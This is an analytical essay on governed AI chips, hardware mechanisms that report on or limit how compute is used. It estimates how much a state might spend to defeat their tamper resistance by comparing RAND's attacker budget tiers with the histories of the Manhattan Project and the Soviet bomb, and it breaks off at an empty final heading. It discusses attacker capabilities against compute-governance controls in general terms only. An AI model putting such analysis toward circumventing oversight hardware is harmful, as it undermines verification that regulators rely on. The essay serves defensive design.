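# What states have spent to acquire strategic technology, and what it implies for attacks on governed AI chips

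## Why chip designers need an estimate of what states will spend

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with built-in mechanisms that report, limit or license what its owner does with it. Apple already uses such a mechanism to block unauthorised apps on the iPhone, and Google uses another to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2024). On a governed AI chip, the mechanism would serve a regulator or a treaty. It might report roughly where the chip is, count the computation used to train a model, or slow the chip drastically when its licence runs out.

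Most of the proposals come from policy researchers and hardware-security specialists, who reason that chips are easier to control than code. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that data and algorithms can be copied freely, whereas advanced chips are physical goods from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. One use is enforcing export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers still get them there, and chips that report their location would make smuggling easier to detect. A much more ambitious use is verifying a treaty on AI development, since rival states would each want proof that the other was keeping to agreed limits.

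The most elaborate design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British government research funder, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor can certify a statement such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train" without revealing the model. It can also enforce rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

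American legislators are considering a simpler version. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips that go abroad. Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a programme of on-site audits. As of 13 November 2026 the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", while Nvidia's representatives had told a cosponsor in private that the company could implement them. That dispute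 is about whether the mechanism can work at all, not about who might try to defeat it or with what resources. The clause that Rehman quotes would require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" but does not name an attacker either.

### What tamper resistance has to achieve

Ordinary chip security protects a device's owner against outsiders. With a governed chip, the owner is the one with a motive to break the security, and can work on the chip undisturbed in their own building. CNAS warned in a January 2024 report that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions of these security mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

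Tamper resistance is how well a device withstands physical or electronic attempts to disable its protections. How much of it a governed chip needs depends on the chip's job. If the chip only has to report past use accurately, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it is enough that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the chip has to limit future use, it must shut itself down before the attacker gets through. The need also depends on how many chips an attacker would have to compromise. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), evading norms on AI development would take many compromised chips, while a few would allow some violations of norms on deployment.

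O'Gara and colleagues call a measure "tamper-proof" if it makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, and "tamper-resistant" if it pushes the cost beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all. A designer who claims either property is therefore making a claim about an attacker budget, meaning the money, people and time that a defender assumes an attacker will commit to one goal. The definitions don't specify how large that budget is.

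Designers need this estimate early. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take a further four years before enough chips carry them. An enclosure that turns out to be too weak cannot be fixed with a software update. Designers also cannot just build the strongest possible enclosure, because protection adds cost, gets in the way of cooling and repairs, and can raise false alarms that interrupt work. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that added cost becomes a significant burden on AI developers at 1–2 percent in a typical case, 5 percent where regulation demands it, and 20 percent where the project has high-level backing.

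### The commercial rule and where it breaks down

In commercial security, a workable rule is to protect a device just enough that the cost of a successful attack, C, exceeds the attacker's gain, G. Any spending beyond that point is waste.

The rule works because the market limits G. If a pirate could sell 100,000 cracked television decoders at a profit of $50 each, the gain would be at most $5 million, so a decoder that costs $10 million to crack is safe from anyone motivated by profit. The same applies to a company that wants to avoid a licence fee on its AI chips. The fee is a known sum, and the company will not rationally spend more than that to avoid it.

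A designer cannot look up such a sum for a state. O'Gara and colleagues say that covert evasion could bring "significant economic or military advantages", which have no market price. Their value to a government depends on what its rivals have and what its leaders fear, and either can change within a chip's working life. A government also does not have to earn back what it spends. The condition that C should exceed G still makes sense in principle, but a designer cannot check whether a given chip meets it.

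The remaining option is to look at how governments have behaved. If a government knowingly paid a certain sum for a strategic technology, the technology was presumably worth at least that much to it. This gives only a lower bound, because the same government might have paid far more if it had needed to. The inference is less reliable where officials misjudged the cost at the outset and then could not bring themselves to stop. It also requires more cases than the usual comparison, the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, because a single extreme example is weak evidence of what states do in general.

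### The attackers that current work assumes

The most explicit figures come from a study by RAND (2024), the American research organisation, of how to protect AI model weights (the learned parameters that give a model its abilities) from theft. The study sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", or OC. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions unchanged, so the scale is still in use.

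| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | One year | Up to $10 million |
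| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The top level describes experts whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art, with infrastructure that a state has built up over decades. Its budget of a billion dollars for 1,000 people comes to $1 million each, or $250,000 a year if the work takes four years. That would pay for salaries and a good deal of equipment, but would leave little for the factories, mines and power stations that some strategic programmes have needed.

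RAND developed the levels "in consultation with experts", and interviewed 32 experts for the study as a whole. It illustrates the scale of state activity with current cyber budgets: at least $3.7 billion for the US Defense Department's cyber operations in 2020, and an alleged $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's. RAND doesn't mention any past programme to acquire a technology in its account of how it built the levels. It describes the round numbers as rough thresholds along a continuum, and they look that way. Its experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower levels, so the scale is least certain at the levels that a designer worried about states would want to use.

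Two further cautions apply when using RAND's $1 billion figure for governed chips. First, RAND had in mind a foreign state secretly stealing weights from a company, whereas a state that wants to unlock its own chips already has them. Second, the figure covers only a single operation and excludes what the state has already built. RAND warns that, for a state with large existing investments, the marginal cost of an attack is much lower than the full cost of developing the capability. A historical programme cost usually includes laboratories and staff training, so it is not directly comparable with RAND's figure.

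Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, uses the same sum, RAND's ceiling for the world's most capable governments, for a non-state attacker. His main adversary is a well-funded group, "e.g., a clandestine $1B project", that wants to unlock chips at scale. He treats a nation-state as a more ambitious case but gives it no budget, and he does not explain where the $1B figure comes from. A chip just strong enough to stop RAND's top attacker would have no margin against the more ambitious state attacker that Petrie describes.

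Ansari's taxonomy, from April 2026, divides adversaries into three tiers but gives no budgets for them. The tiers are commercial firms that want to escape fees or reporting duties, well-resourced non-state groups that operate from permissive jurisdictions, and nation-states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. For firms and non-state groups, Ansari keeps the commercial rule that circumvention should cost more than compliance. For states, Ansari instead asks that tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material.

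This is a sensible way around the missing price, but it depends on inspectors getting access and on the state caring whether it is caught. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a distinction between covertly adversarial settings, in which attackers will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, and openly adversarial ones, in which they will spend very heavily and do not care who knows. Evidence of tampering does not stop an openly adversarial attacker, so cost is again the only barrier. Ansari argues that working through thousands of chips one at a time is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". That may well be right, but it depends on the state's budget, for which Ansari gives no figure.

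In an appendix section headed "How Secure is Secure Enough?", Petrie and Aarne say that the cost of circumvention should outweigh the benefits "for most actors in most circumstances". This is the commercial rule, but it allows exceptions, and the most likely exception is a powerful state that believes its security is at stake. The standard is also weaker than the one in the companion paper, where Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that could resist "even highly-motivated nation states". Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state cheating in secret might use hundreds of specialists, and that one openly breaking a treaty might deploy thousands of technical experts. They don't estimate what either effort would cost, and they give no costs for the historical episodes they mention, such as the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They do estimate the cost of their own roadmap for a working flexHEG, at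 $10 million to $100 million.

None of these works bases its description of the attacker on what states have spent in the past. The figures come from expert judgement or are simply assumed. They could still be right, but nobody has checked them against past spending.

### Costs and measures

Published figures for past programmes often mix up different costs, which an invented example can help separate. Suppose a country wants to make a precision furnace that its rivals refuse to sell. It pays middlemen $20 million for drawings and two sample furnaces. This is the acquisition cost, the money spent obtaining designs, samples or equipment from abroad, by theft or purchase. The country then spends $380 million on a factory, training workers and remaking parts until the furnaces run properly. This is the replication cost, the money spent turning what it obtained into working production at home.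 It also loses $100 million on a design of its own that it abandons. The programme cost is everything it spent to get the technology working, which in this case is $500 million over six years.

Suppose the rivals had been willing to sell, and the country could have bought a licensed factory for $200 million and had it running in two years. The cost of denial is the extra $300 million and four years the country needed because its rivals refused. Denial here means any effort by one state to keep a technology from another, whether by secrecy, export controls, interdiction or built-in limits. Unlike the other costs, this one is not recorded in any accounts, because it depends on a comparison with a sale that did not happen.

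Confusing these costs leads to large errors. In the example, the acquisition cost is 4 percent of the programme cost, so an analyst who counted only the price of the stolen drawings would underestimate the programme cost by a factor of 25. The cost of denial is the closest match for governed chips, but it is also the hardest to establish. A chip's protections are a form of denial, and the designer wants to know how much extra a state will pay to get past them.

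Constant dollars, share of GDP and a count of people make the historical cases comparable. Constant dollars remove inflation by restating every sum in the prices of a single year. Share of GDP is a year's spending divided by the value of everything the economy produced that year. It shows the burden of the spending, since $1 billion is 0.1 percent of a $1 trillion economy but 5 percent of a $20 billion one. A count of people is useful when spending figures are misleading, such as when a state sets its own wages and prices or uses forced labour.

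The last measure is time in years, which may matter as much as money for chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that an older generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. A state that took six years to defeat the protections on today's chips would probably end up with hardware too old for frontier development, unless its method also worked on later chips.

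## The Manhattan Project: what a state paid to be first

The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb programme, in 1942, and the United States dropped two of the project's bombs on Japan in 1945. By the end of that year the project had cost $1.89 billion, unadjusted for inflation. Brookings, an American research institute, gives that total and the breakdown below, using figures from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the project.

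| Site or item | Purpose | Cost to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials | Mostly uranium, plus graphite and fluorine | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | Work outside the main sites | $70 million | 4% |
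| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up material for the reactors | $27 million | 1% |

This is close to a full programme cost, since it includes the factories, raw materials, wages and workers' towns, but a few things are missing. Brookings leaves out the $76 million (in 1996 prices) the Army Air Forces spent adapting 46 bombers and training their crews. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Energy Department, adds that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind electromagnets, because copper was scarce. A state without such a reserve would have had to buy the metal.

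### Why the material cost more than the bomb

An atomic bomb needs kilograms of a material whose atoms split in a runaway chain reaction. The two candidates in 1942 were uranium-235 and plutonium, and nobody had produced either in quantity.

Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1 percent heavier, so the engineers at Oak Ridge had to separate the two by weight. In the K-25 plant, they pumped uranium gas through barriers with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. The lighter molecules got through slightly more easily, but each pass achieved very little, so the plan of December 1942 called for 4,600 separation units. In the Y-12 plant, they sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of lighter atoms more, and collected the two streams separately. Gosling notes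 that a single machine of the 1940 type would have taken 27,000 years to produce one gram. K-25 cost $512 million and Y-12 cost $478 million.

Plutonium is easier to isolate than uranium-235 because it is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two. But a reactor first has to make it by exposing uranium to neutrons. The reactor design for Hanford called for 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. The uranium came out so radioactive that workers had to process it by remote control, in a plant that scaled up a laboratory procedure roughly a billionfold.

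The historian Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that some 80 percent of the money went on the plants that produced the fissile material. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapon, was tiny by comparison. Wellerstein argues that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Nearly three-quarters of all spending was on "plant", which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, rather than "operations". An average cost per bomb therefore means little. Brookings divides the total by the four bombs of 1945 and gets $5 billion each in 1996 prices, but the plants could go on making material for many more.

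Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, cost $1.18 billion in Wellerstein's 2012 dollars, close to the $1 billion budget that RAND assumes for its most capable attacker. The whole Manhattan Project cost about 25 times as much as Los Alamos. How much an attacker would need to spend to break a governed chip will depend heavily on whether the work is more like designing a bomb or producing the material for it.

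### The workforce

Employment peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944, about 0.2 percent of the American labour force, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand at most. Over the project's life, to the end of 1946, contractors made about 610,000 hires, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the end of the war.

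The peak and the total differ so much because people kept leaving. Average monthly turnover was 20 percent among construction workers at Hanford and 17 percent among those at Oak Ridge, though only 6.6 percent among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants. About a quarter of the Hanford builders who resigned were ill, 13 percent blamed the working conditions, and only 2 percent complained about wages. Other builders left because the construction was finished. The total also counts hires rather than individuals, so anyone who quit and came back appears twice. The peak is the better figure for comparison with other programmes because it shows how many people the state had to pay and house at one time.

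### Paying for several methods at once

In May 1942 the United States was considering four ways to produce bomb material: gaseous diffusion (later K-25), electromagnetic separation (later Y-12), the centrifuge, and the plutonium reactor. James Conant, the president of Harvard, who helped to direct the research, was largely responsible for the choice. He could back all four, in what the Nuclear Museum describes as a "Napoleonic" programme, or choose one, though none was clearly the best. He and the scientists in charge recommended pursuing all four.

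They did so because they thought they were in a race. Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project from September 1942, told scientists that time mattered more than money and that they should pursue several designs if none stood out. He and his colleagues dropped the centrifuge that November, after vibration kept breaking its parts. They took the other three methods to full scale without building the usual pilot plants.

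The haste led to setbacks. The first Y-12 units broke down almost at once, and Groves shut them off in December 1943 to send the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. K-25 still had no usable barrier at the start of 1944. Groves responded by spending more on each method. He doubled the size of Y-12, ordered a crash programme on barriers and added a third uranium plant, S-50, for another $16 million. In the end he used the uranium plants in combination, feeding slightly enriched uranium from one into another. Nobody had planned this in 1942, and it was possible only because he had kept all the methods going.

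No account lists what this insurance cost, but the site figures allow a rough estimate. Plutonium alone would have produced a bomb by July 1945, when the army tested one in New Mexico. With hindsight, the United States could have done without the three uranium plants, which cost $1.01 billion, or 53 percent of the total. If it had relied on uranium alone, it would have saved the cost of Hanford and of the pilot reactor site at Oak Ridge, about $417 million or 22 percent. Between a fifth and a half of the budget therefore paid for a second route. That money still bought a usable weapon, since the Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb plutonium. The heavy water plants were closer to pure insurance, because they produced an alternative to graphite for the reactors that the project used little during the war.

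### How the estimate grew

The US government's first funding was $6,000 for graphite and uranium in February 1940. President Roosevelt had agreed to support research the previous October, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany was probably doing the same. In November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. By then, American officials had read a British report that concluded a bomb was feasible within about two years, and they knew that a large part of a leading Berlin institute was working on uranium.

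Later estimates were still too low. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the original estimate at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Groves recalled in his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week* (2025), that when he took the job nobody expected the project's total cost to reach $100 million.

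In December 1942, Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, made the decisive request, asking for about $400 million in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942). Gosling says $500 million, but the lower figure is in Bush's own text. Bush gave two reasons for the increase. Scientists now thought an efficient bomb needed 25 kilograms of material, up from 5 to 10 in June, and larger bombs meant larger plants. They also still had three production methods, when they had hoped to be down to one or two by then. He warned that the exact amount could not be estimated "even approximately".

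Bush thought it highly improbable that Hitler would have a bomb in 1943, but entirely possible that the Germans were six months or a year ahead. He admitted that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". Fear of a German lead was the basis for the largest single commitment to the project, the programme Roosevelt approved on 28 December. That fear was mistaken. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of that year that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never organised one on an industrial scale.

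Bush's construction estimates for the diffusion and plutonium plants were about a third of the actual cost. He expected the diffusion plant, K-25, to cost $150 million, but construction and other plant costs came to $458 million, even though engineers had since dropped its most troublesome part. He expected the plutonium plant at Hanford to cost $100million, and the same costs there came to $340 million. Y-12 rose from $10 million to $301 million, but mostly because Groves turned a small plant for making samples into a main production site.

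Spending peaked in 1944 at $939 million. By that November, the American mission sent to investigate the German programme had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The United States still spent another $529 million between December 1944 and August 1945, according to monthly accounts posted in reply to Wellerstein's article on the workforce. In April 1945, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb's purpose was to win the war more quickly and to keep an American lead.

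Hardly anyone outside the government could object. In February 1944, congressional leaders had given the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque, knowing little about its purpose. A year later Patterson (1945), the department's second-ranking official, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the project's size and cost. He had just told a House subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion and had declined to answer several other questions, but the subcommittee raised no opposition.

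This history weakens the case for treating $1.89 billion as the price that American leaders put on the bomb. Roosevelt approved $400 million in 1942 without being asked for the full sum, and each later increase went toward finishing a project that was already partly paid for. He might have agreed to the full amount, since there is no sign of a ceiling. Bush did name one condition, about time. He wrote that without top priority for labour and materials, delays might make it inadvisable to continue at all for use in the war.

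### Converting the cost into present money

The usual way to convert the project's cost to later dollars is with a price index, which measures how much prices have risen. The Congressional Research Service starts from $2.2 billion, the cost to the end of 1946, and gets $22 billion in 2008 dollars with an index that covers everything the economy produces. Brookings gets $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars from the smaller 1945 total. Wellerstein gets $30 billion in 2012 dollars with an index based on the cost of production labour, which he chose because most of the work was construction. Wages have risen faster than prices since the 1940s, so this kind of index gives a larger figure. Depending on the index, *origins of the nuclear black budget* (2011) puts Bush's $400 million request at $5 billion to $10 billion. For the whole project, though, every version comes to tens of billions of dollars.

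Measuring the project's cost as a share of GDP gives a much bigger number. The Congressional Research Service puts spending in the peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP. (A note to its table gives that year as 1946, but the percentage fits 1944, when spending was more than three times as high.) *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) applies the same 0.4 percent to the US economy of 2025 and gets about $122 billion a year.

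The $122 billion is for one year and the other figures are for the whole project, but the gap remains if both methods start from the 1944 figure of $939 million. The Congressional Research Service's index multiplies it by 10 and Wellerstein's by 16, which gives $9 billion to $15 billion. A little of the remaining difference is due to inflation since 2008 and 2012. Most of it is because the American economy produces many times more than it did in 1944, so 0.4 percent of it buys many times more, and a price index doesn't adjust for that growth.

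A price index can estimate what it would cost to build Oak Ridge and Hanford again, but someone attacking chips would be buying entirely different things. Share of GDP is closer to what a chip designer needs to know, because it measures how heavy a burden a government accepted. It doesn't measure how much an attack would cost. A state willing to spend $122 billion a year on breaking chips might run out of useful things to buy long before it had spent that much.

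Berg and Ho assumed political support and asked how much computing power this much money would buy. They were not predicting that any government would spend it. They also tried a higher figure, the 0.8 percent of GDP that went to NASA at the height of the Apollo programme. That comes to about $244 billion a year, which they found was in line with projected private purchases of AI chips.

The United States has also spent this share of GDP on a single technical goal in peacetime. The Congressional Research Service finds that Apollo, excluding the rest of NASA, peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, as the Manhattan Project had. Apollo cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 years. It took a larger share of federal spending, 2.2 percent against 1 percent, because the wartime budget was so large. But two famous programmes are a biased sample. In the same comparison, federal energy research after the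 oil shocks of the 1970s never exceeded 0.1 percent of GDP.

### A project that nobody was blocking

No other state was keeping the United States from building the bomb. Vannevar Bush reported in 1942 that enough uranium ore for the whole programme was in hand or on the way, with supplies from Canada and the Congo. British scientists had been sharing their results freely. DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, worked for its costs plus one dollar. The project's secrecy was meant to keep others out, but it failed to stop Soviet spies.

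The United States spent the whole $1.89 billion on developing and producing the bomb, and none of it on overcoming another state's efforts to deny it materials or equipment. It spent more than the bare minimum because it wanted the bomb quickly and did not know which method would work. The total is good evidence of what a rich state at war would spend on a weapon it thought decisive, but not of how much more that state would have spent if a rival had controlled the uranium ore or refused to sell it the pumps.

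## The Soviet atomic bomb: stolen designs and the industry needed to use them

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. It built the bomb in a country wrecked by war, while the United States tried to keep the technology to itself, but it had very good spies. Comparing how much the Soviet Union saved by stealing the design with how much it still had to spend to use it helps show what denial can achieve.

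### What the Soviet Union was up against

By 1942 Britain, the United States and Germany had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. That year Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy of Sciences whether fission had military uses. The academy replied that it had no data on foreign work and thought a weapon unlikely during the war. *Роль разведки в создании первых образцов советского ядерного оружия* (Zhang, 2023), a study of declassified Soviet documents, concludes that espionage was the Soviet bomb project's only source of information in its early stages.

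The United States itself gave up some of this secrecy days after the bombing of Nagasaki, when it released the Smyth Report, an edited official account of the Manhattan Project that showed scientists what they could discuss in public. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who extracted plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, recalled at a 1996 reunion of Soviet bomb veterans that the report had helped (Reed and Kramish, *Trinity at Dubna*).

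The lack of uranium looked like a stronger barrier. The United States and Britain bought up ore together from 1944, and Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that the Americans brought the mines of the Belgian Congo, South Africa and Canada under their control. The Soviet Union had mined no uranium before 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, started with 700 grams of uranium powder and wanted 200 tonnes of pure metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for an industrial one. In Medvedev's view, this shortage was the main reason the Americans hoped for a monopoly.

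Export controls on equipment probably mattered least for the first bomb, because they came late. The United States began licensing exports to the Soviet bloc in 1948, and CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies coordinated their controls, started work only in 1950. The project also preferred to make everything it could at home, whatever the cost. It bought abroad only the instruments, equipment and special materials that Soviet factories were still learning to make, according to *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта* (Artemov 2020), by a historian at the Russian Academy of Sciences who has worked through the project's archives.

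### Getting round the uranium shortage

The Soviet uranium shortage first eased in 1945, when a Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001), a study for the US Air Force Academy. The Germans had taken part of it from Belgium, which got its uranium from the Congo, so some of it probably came from the mines that the Americans now controlled. Kurchatov used the German uranium in his experimental reactor, F-1, which held 45 tons and started up on 25 December 1946. Reed and Kramish think the find saved perhaps a year.

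Mining took longer. In Central Asia, donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths, 75 to 100 kilograms at a time, and nobody volunteered to work there. In December 1944 Stalin handed the mines to the NKVD, the secret police, which also ran the labour camps. By 1947 its Central Asian combine was processing 176,000 tonnes of ore a year, enough for about 25 tonnes of metal. In 1950 it processed more than 600,000 tonnes with 18,000 workers, of whom 7,210 were prisoners. Meanwhile more than 250 survey teams searched the whole country and found 50 deposits. The Soviet uranium stock grew from 5 tonnes in 1945 to 6,800 tonnes in 1955.

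Even so, the project depended on Eastern Europe for uranium. Artemov says mines there supplied 80 percent of its raw material, and that prisoners of war, deportees and political convicts made up much of the workforce. Medvedev gives a lower share of almost half for the uranium that went into new reactors at the start of 1953. He also notes that German stocks and mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany provided most of the fuel for the first industrial reactor in 1948.

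The mines are the clearest expense that the American policy of denying uranium imposed on the Soviet Union, although none of these accounts gives a figure for it. With access to ore from the Congo, the Soviet Union would not have needed tens of thousands of people to dig poor ore out of remote mountains. The policy might also have caused a long delay if the Red Army had not occupied the parts of Europe that had uranium.

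### What the spies supplied

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British mission and passed what he learned to Soviet intelligence without pay. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also spied for the Soviet Union. Other agents reported from Britain, the United States and Canada. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, holds that Soviet physicists would eventually have built a bomb without espionage.

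At first the reports had little effect. In 1941 Soviet agents obtained the British study that found a bomb feasible, but Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, did nothing with it. The secret services kept almost all such material to themselves until October 1942, the month after Stalin approved a small atomic project. According to Zhang, once Kurchatov could read the reports, he learned that plutonium might work in a bomb as well as uranium-235 does, and by July 1943 he had made plutonium a priority.

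The later material was more practical. In mid-1944 military intelligence delivered calculations, test records, exact drawings and instrument data for the first American reactor, along with a secret handbook of the physical constants a designer would need. From the end of that year, reports from Los Alamos gave the measured properties of uranium-235 and plutonium, and then the structure of the bomb. Soviet scientists also learned of implosion from these reports. In this method, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction runs away. They had been studying a simpler method, which fires one piece of material into another. A source in Canada also handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-233.

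According to Zhang, this intelligence let Soviet scientists skip early experiments on separating uranium and greatly shortened the time they needed to build reactors. Much of the evidence comes from what Kurchatov and the secret services wrote at the time. Some of their praise for the intelligence may be inflated, because the services had an interest in praising their own work and Kurchatov reported to the man who ran them. The laboratory's research plans changed soon after the reports arrived, which is stronger evidence that the intelligence influenced its work.

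### Why the first bomb was a copy

After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's top priority and put Beria in charge. The project's leaders then had to decide how closely to follow the Americans. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best-known physicists, argued that the Soviet Union could never catch up by relying on foreign experience. Beria and Kurchatov thought a separate path would raise the risk of failure and delay the bomb indefinitely. Stalin sided with them, as Artemov recounts. Kapitsa, who had also complained to Stalin about Beria's treatment of scientists, left the project in December 1945.

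According to Scientific Russia's *29 августа 1949 года испытали советскую ядерную бомбу*, Stalin trusted his intelligence officers more than his scientists, and even the chief designer, Yuly Khariton, could read only selected pages of the documentation.

Copying also made technical sense. The Americans had already tested a plutonium implosion bomb, so if the Soviet version failed, the fault would lie in its manufacture rather than its design. Kurchatov also expected a plutonium bomb to need less uranium ore, which the Soviet Union was short of. Soviet scientists worked on a uranium bomb in parallel for a time, but dropped it when it proved less efficient.

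### What the spies could not supply

Vladimir Barkovsky handled technical intelligence in London during the war and later directed it for the whole Soviet Union. At the 1996 reunion he said that spying had brought the first test forward, but that the information was useful only to scientists who could interpret it. Practical know-how was much harder to obtain. Even with contacts at both Hanford and Oak Ridge, the Soviet Union found it virtually impossible to steal the details of reprocessing fuel rods, working the metals or making the weapon's parts. Speaking to a room full of bomb designers may have made Barkovsky more modest, but as a career intelligence officer he had little reason to understate what spies had done.

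Sokhina and her colleagues at Mayak, the plutonium complex in the Urals, lacked a working process for purifying plutonium. The one they had was supposed to purify it by a factor of a million but achieved only 860, and they had to develop it again from scratch with university laboratory equipment and no shielding. By the end of March 1949 they had made their first sample of plutonium metal, which weighed 8.7 grams. Dust fires scattered plutonium oxide through the building, and Sokhina swept it off the rafters with a broom. Only 40 percent of the metal made it through fabrication.

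Graphite for the reactors caused similar trouble. The managers of the Moscow factory making it decided the required purity was impossible and began delivering substandard material. Beria's committee summoned those responsible, and one later said they left feeling as if someone had taken a noose from their necks. The factory had to change its process and replace all its equipment.

In PIR Center's *Интервью с А.К. Чернышевым* (2023), A. K. Chernyshev says that the "physical scheme" of the bomb came from abroad and that the Soviet Union created all the technology and production, including the first reactor. He slightly overstates the Soviet contribution, given the American reactor drawings that Zhang found in the record, and he leaves out the Germans. By the end of 1948, about 300 German specialists and skilled workers were in the Soviet Union, working on purifying uranium and separating its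 isotopes. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, received the country's highest civilian honour for his work on uranium metal. The authorities kept the Germans away from weapon design, but in metallurgy documents were of limited use, and people with experience were probably more valuable.

### Two ways to enrich uranium

Soviet leaders knew that the Americans had used several methods to make bomb material and decided to do the same. They planned three large plants at once: one for plutonium, one to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion and one to enrich it electromagnetically. They expected each to cost about the same to build but had no clear idea what any of them would cost to run.

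Soviet engineers developed the technology for the diffusion plant themselves, according to Artemov. Zhang's documents suggest that this was truer of the machinery than of the choice of method, since intelligence had helped persuade Kurchatov that diffusion was the most promising one. To get the machines, the project made two factories compete, as Artemov (2019) describes in more detail in *Мобилизация и конкуренция в советском атомном проекте*. An artillery works in Gorky and the Kirov works in Leningrad each built 20 machines by the end of 1946. Gorky's were better and filled the first section of the plant. The Kirov works then replaced the heads of its design departments, rebuilt its workshops and won the second section, and the director in Gorky lost his job. Between 1946 and 1952 the two factories developed more than 40 designs, of which 17 went into production.

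When engineers started up the first section, the uranium it produced was not rich enough for a bomb. Beria came to find out why in September 1949, the month after the successful plutonium test, but nobody could give him a coherent answer. He told the managers that the country had given them everything they had asked for and that they had three months. Otherwise, he said, they should start drying rusks, the bread that prisoners took to the camps. The project sent more money and more scientists, including Germans, but the plant did not reach its planned capacity until the end of 1950.

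The first section of the electromagnetic plant opened at about the same time and proved far less efficient. The project closed it and gave the buildings and equipment to a factory that assembled bombs. Soviet scientists had taken up the method after spies reported in 1944 that an American physicist had used it to produce a few grams of uranium-235. The Americans had built their electromagnetic plant as a hedge, so Soviet spending on the method was partly a result of American uncertainty about which method would work. The method later proved useful for the hydrogen bomb. *Премирование за научные работы по специальным заданиям правительства* (Kozlov 2024) lists prizes among the awards for that weapon in 1953 for using the method to separate lithium-6, one of its ingredients.

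### The money and the people

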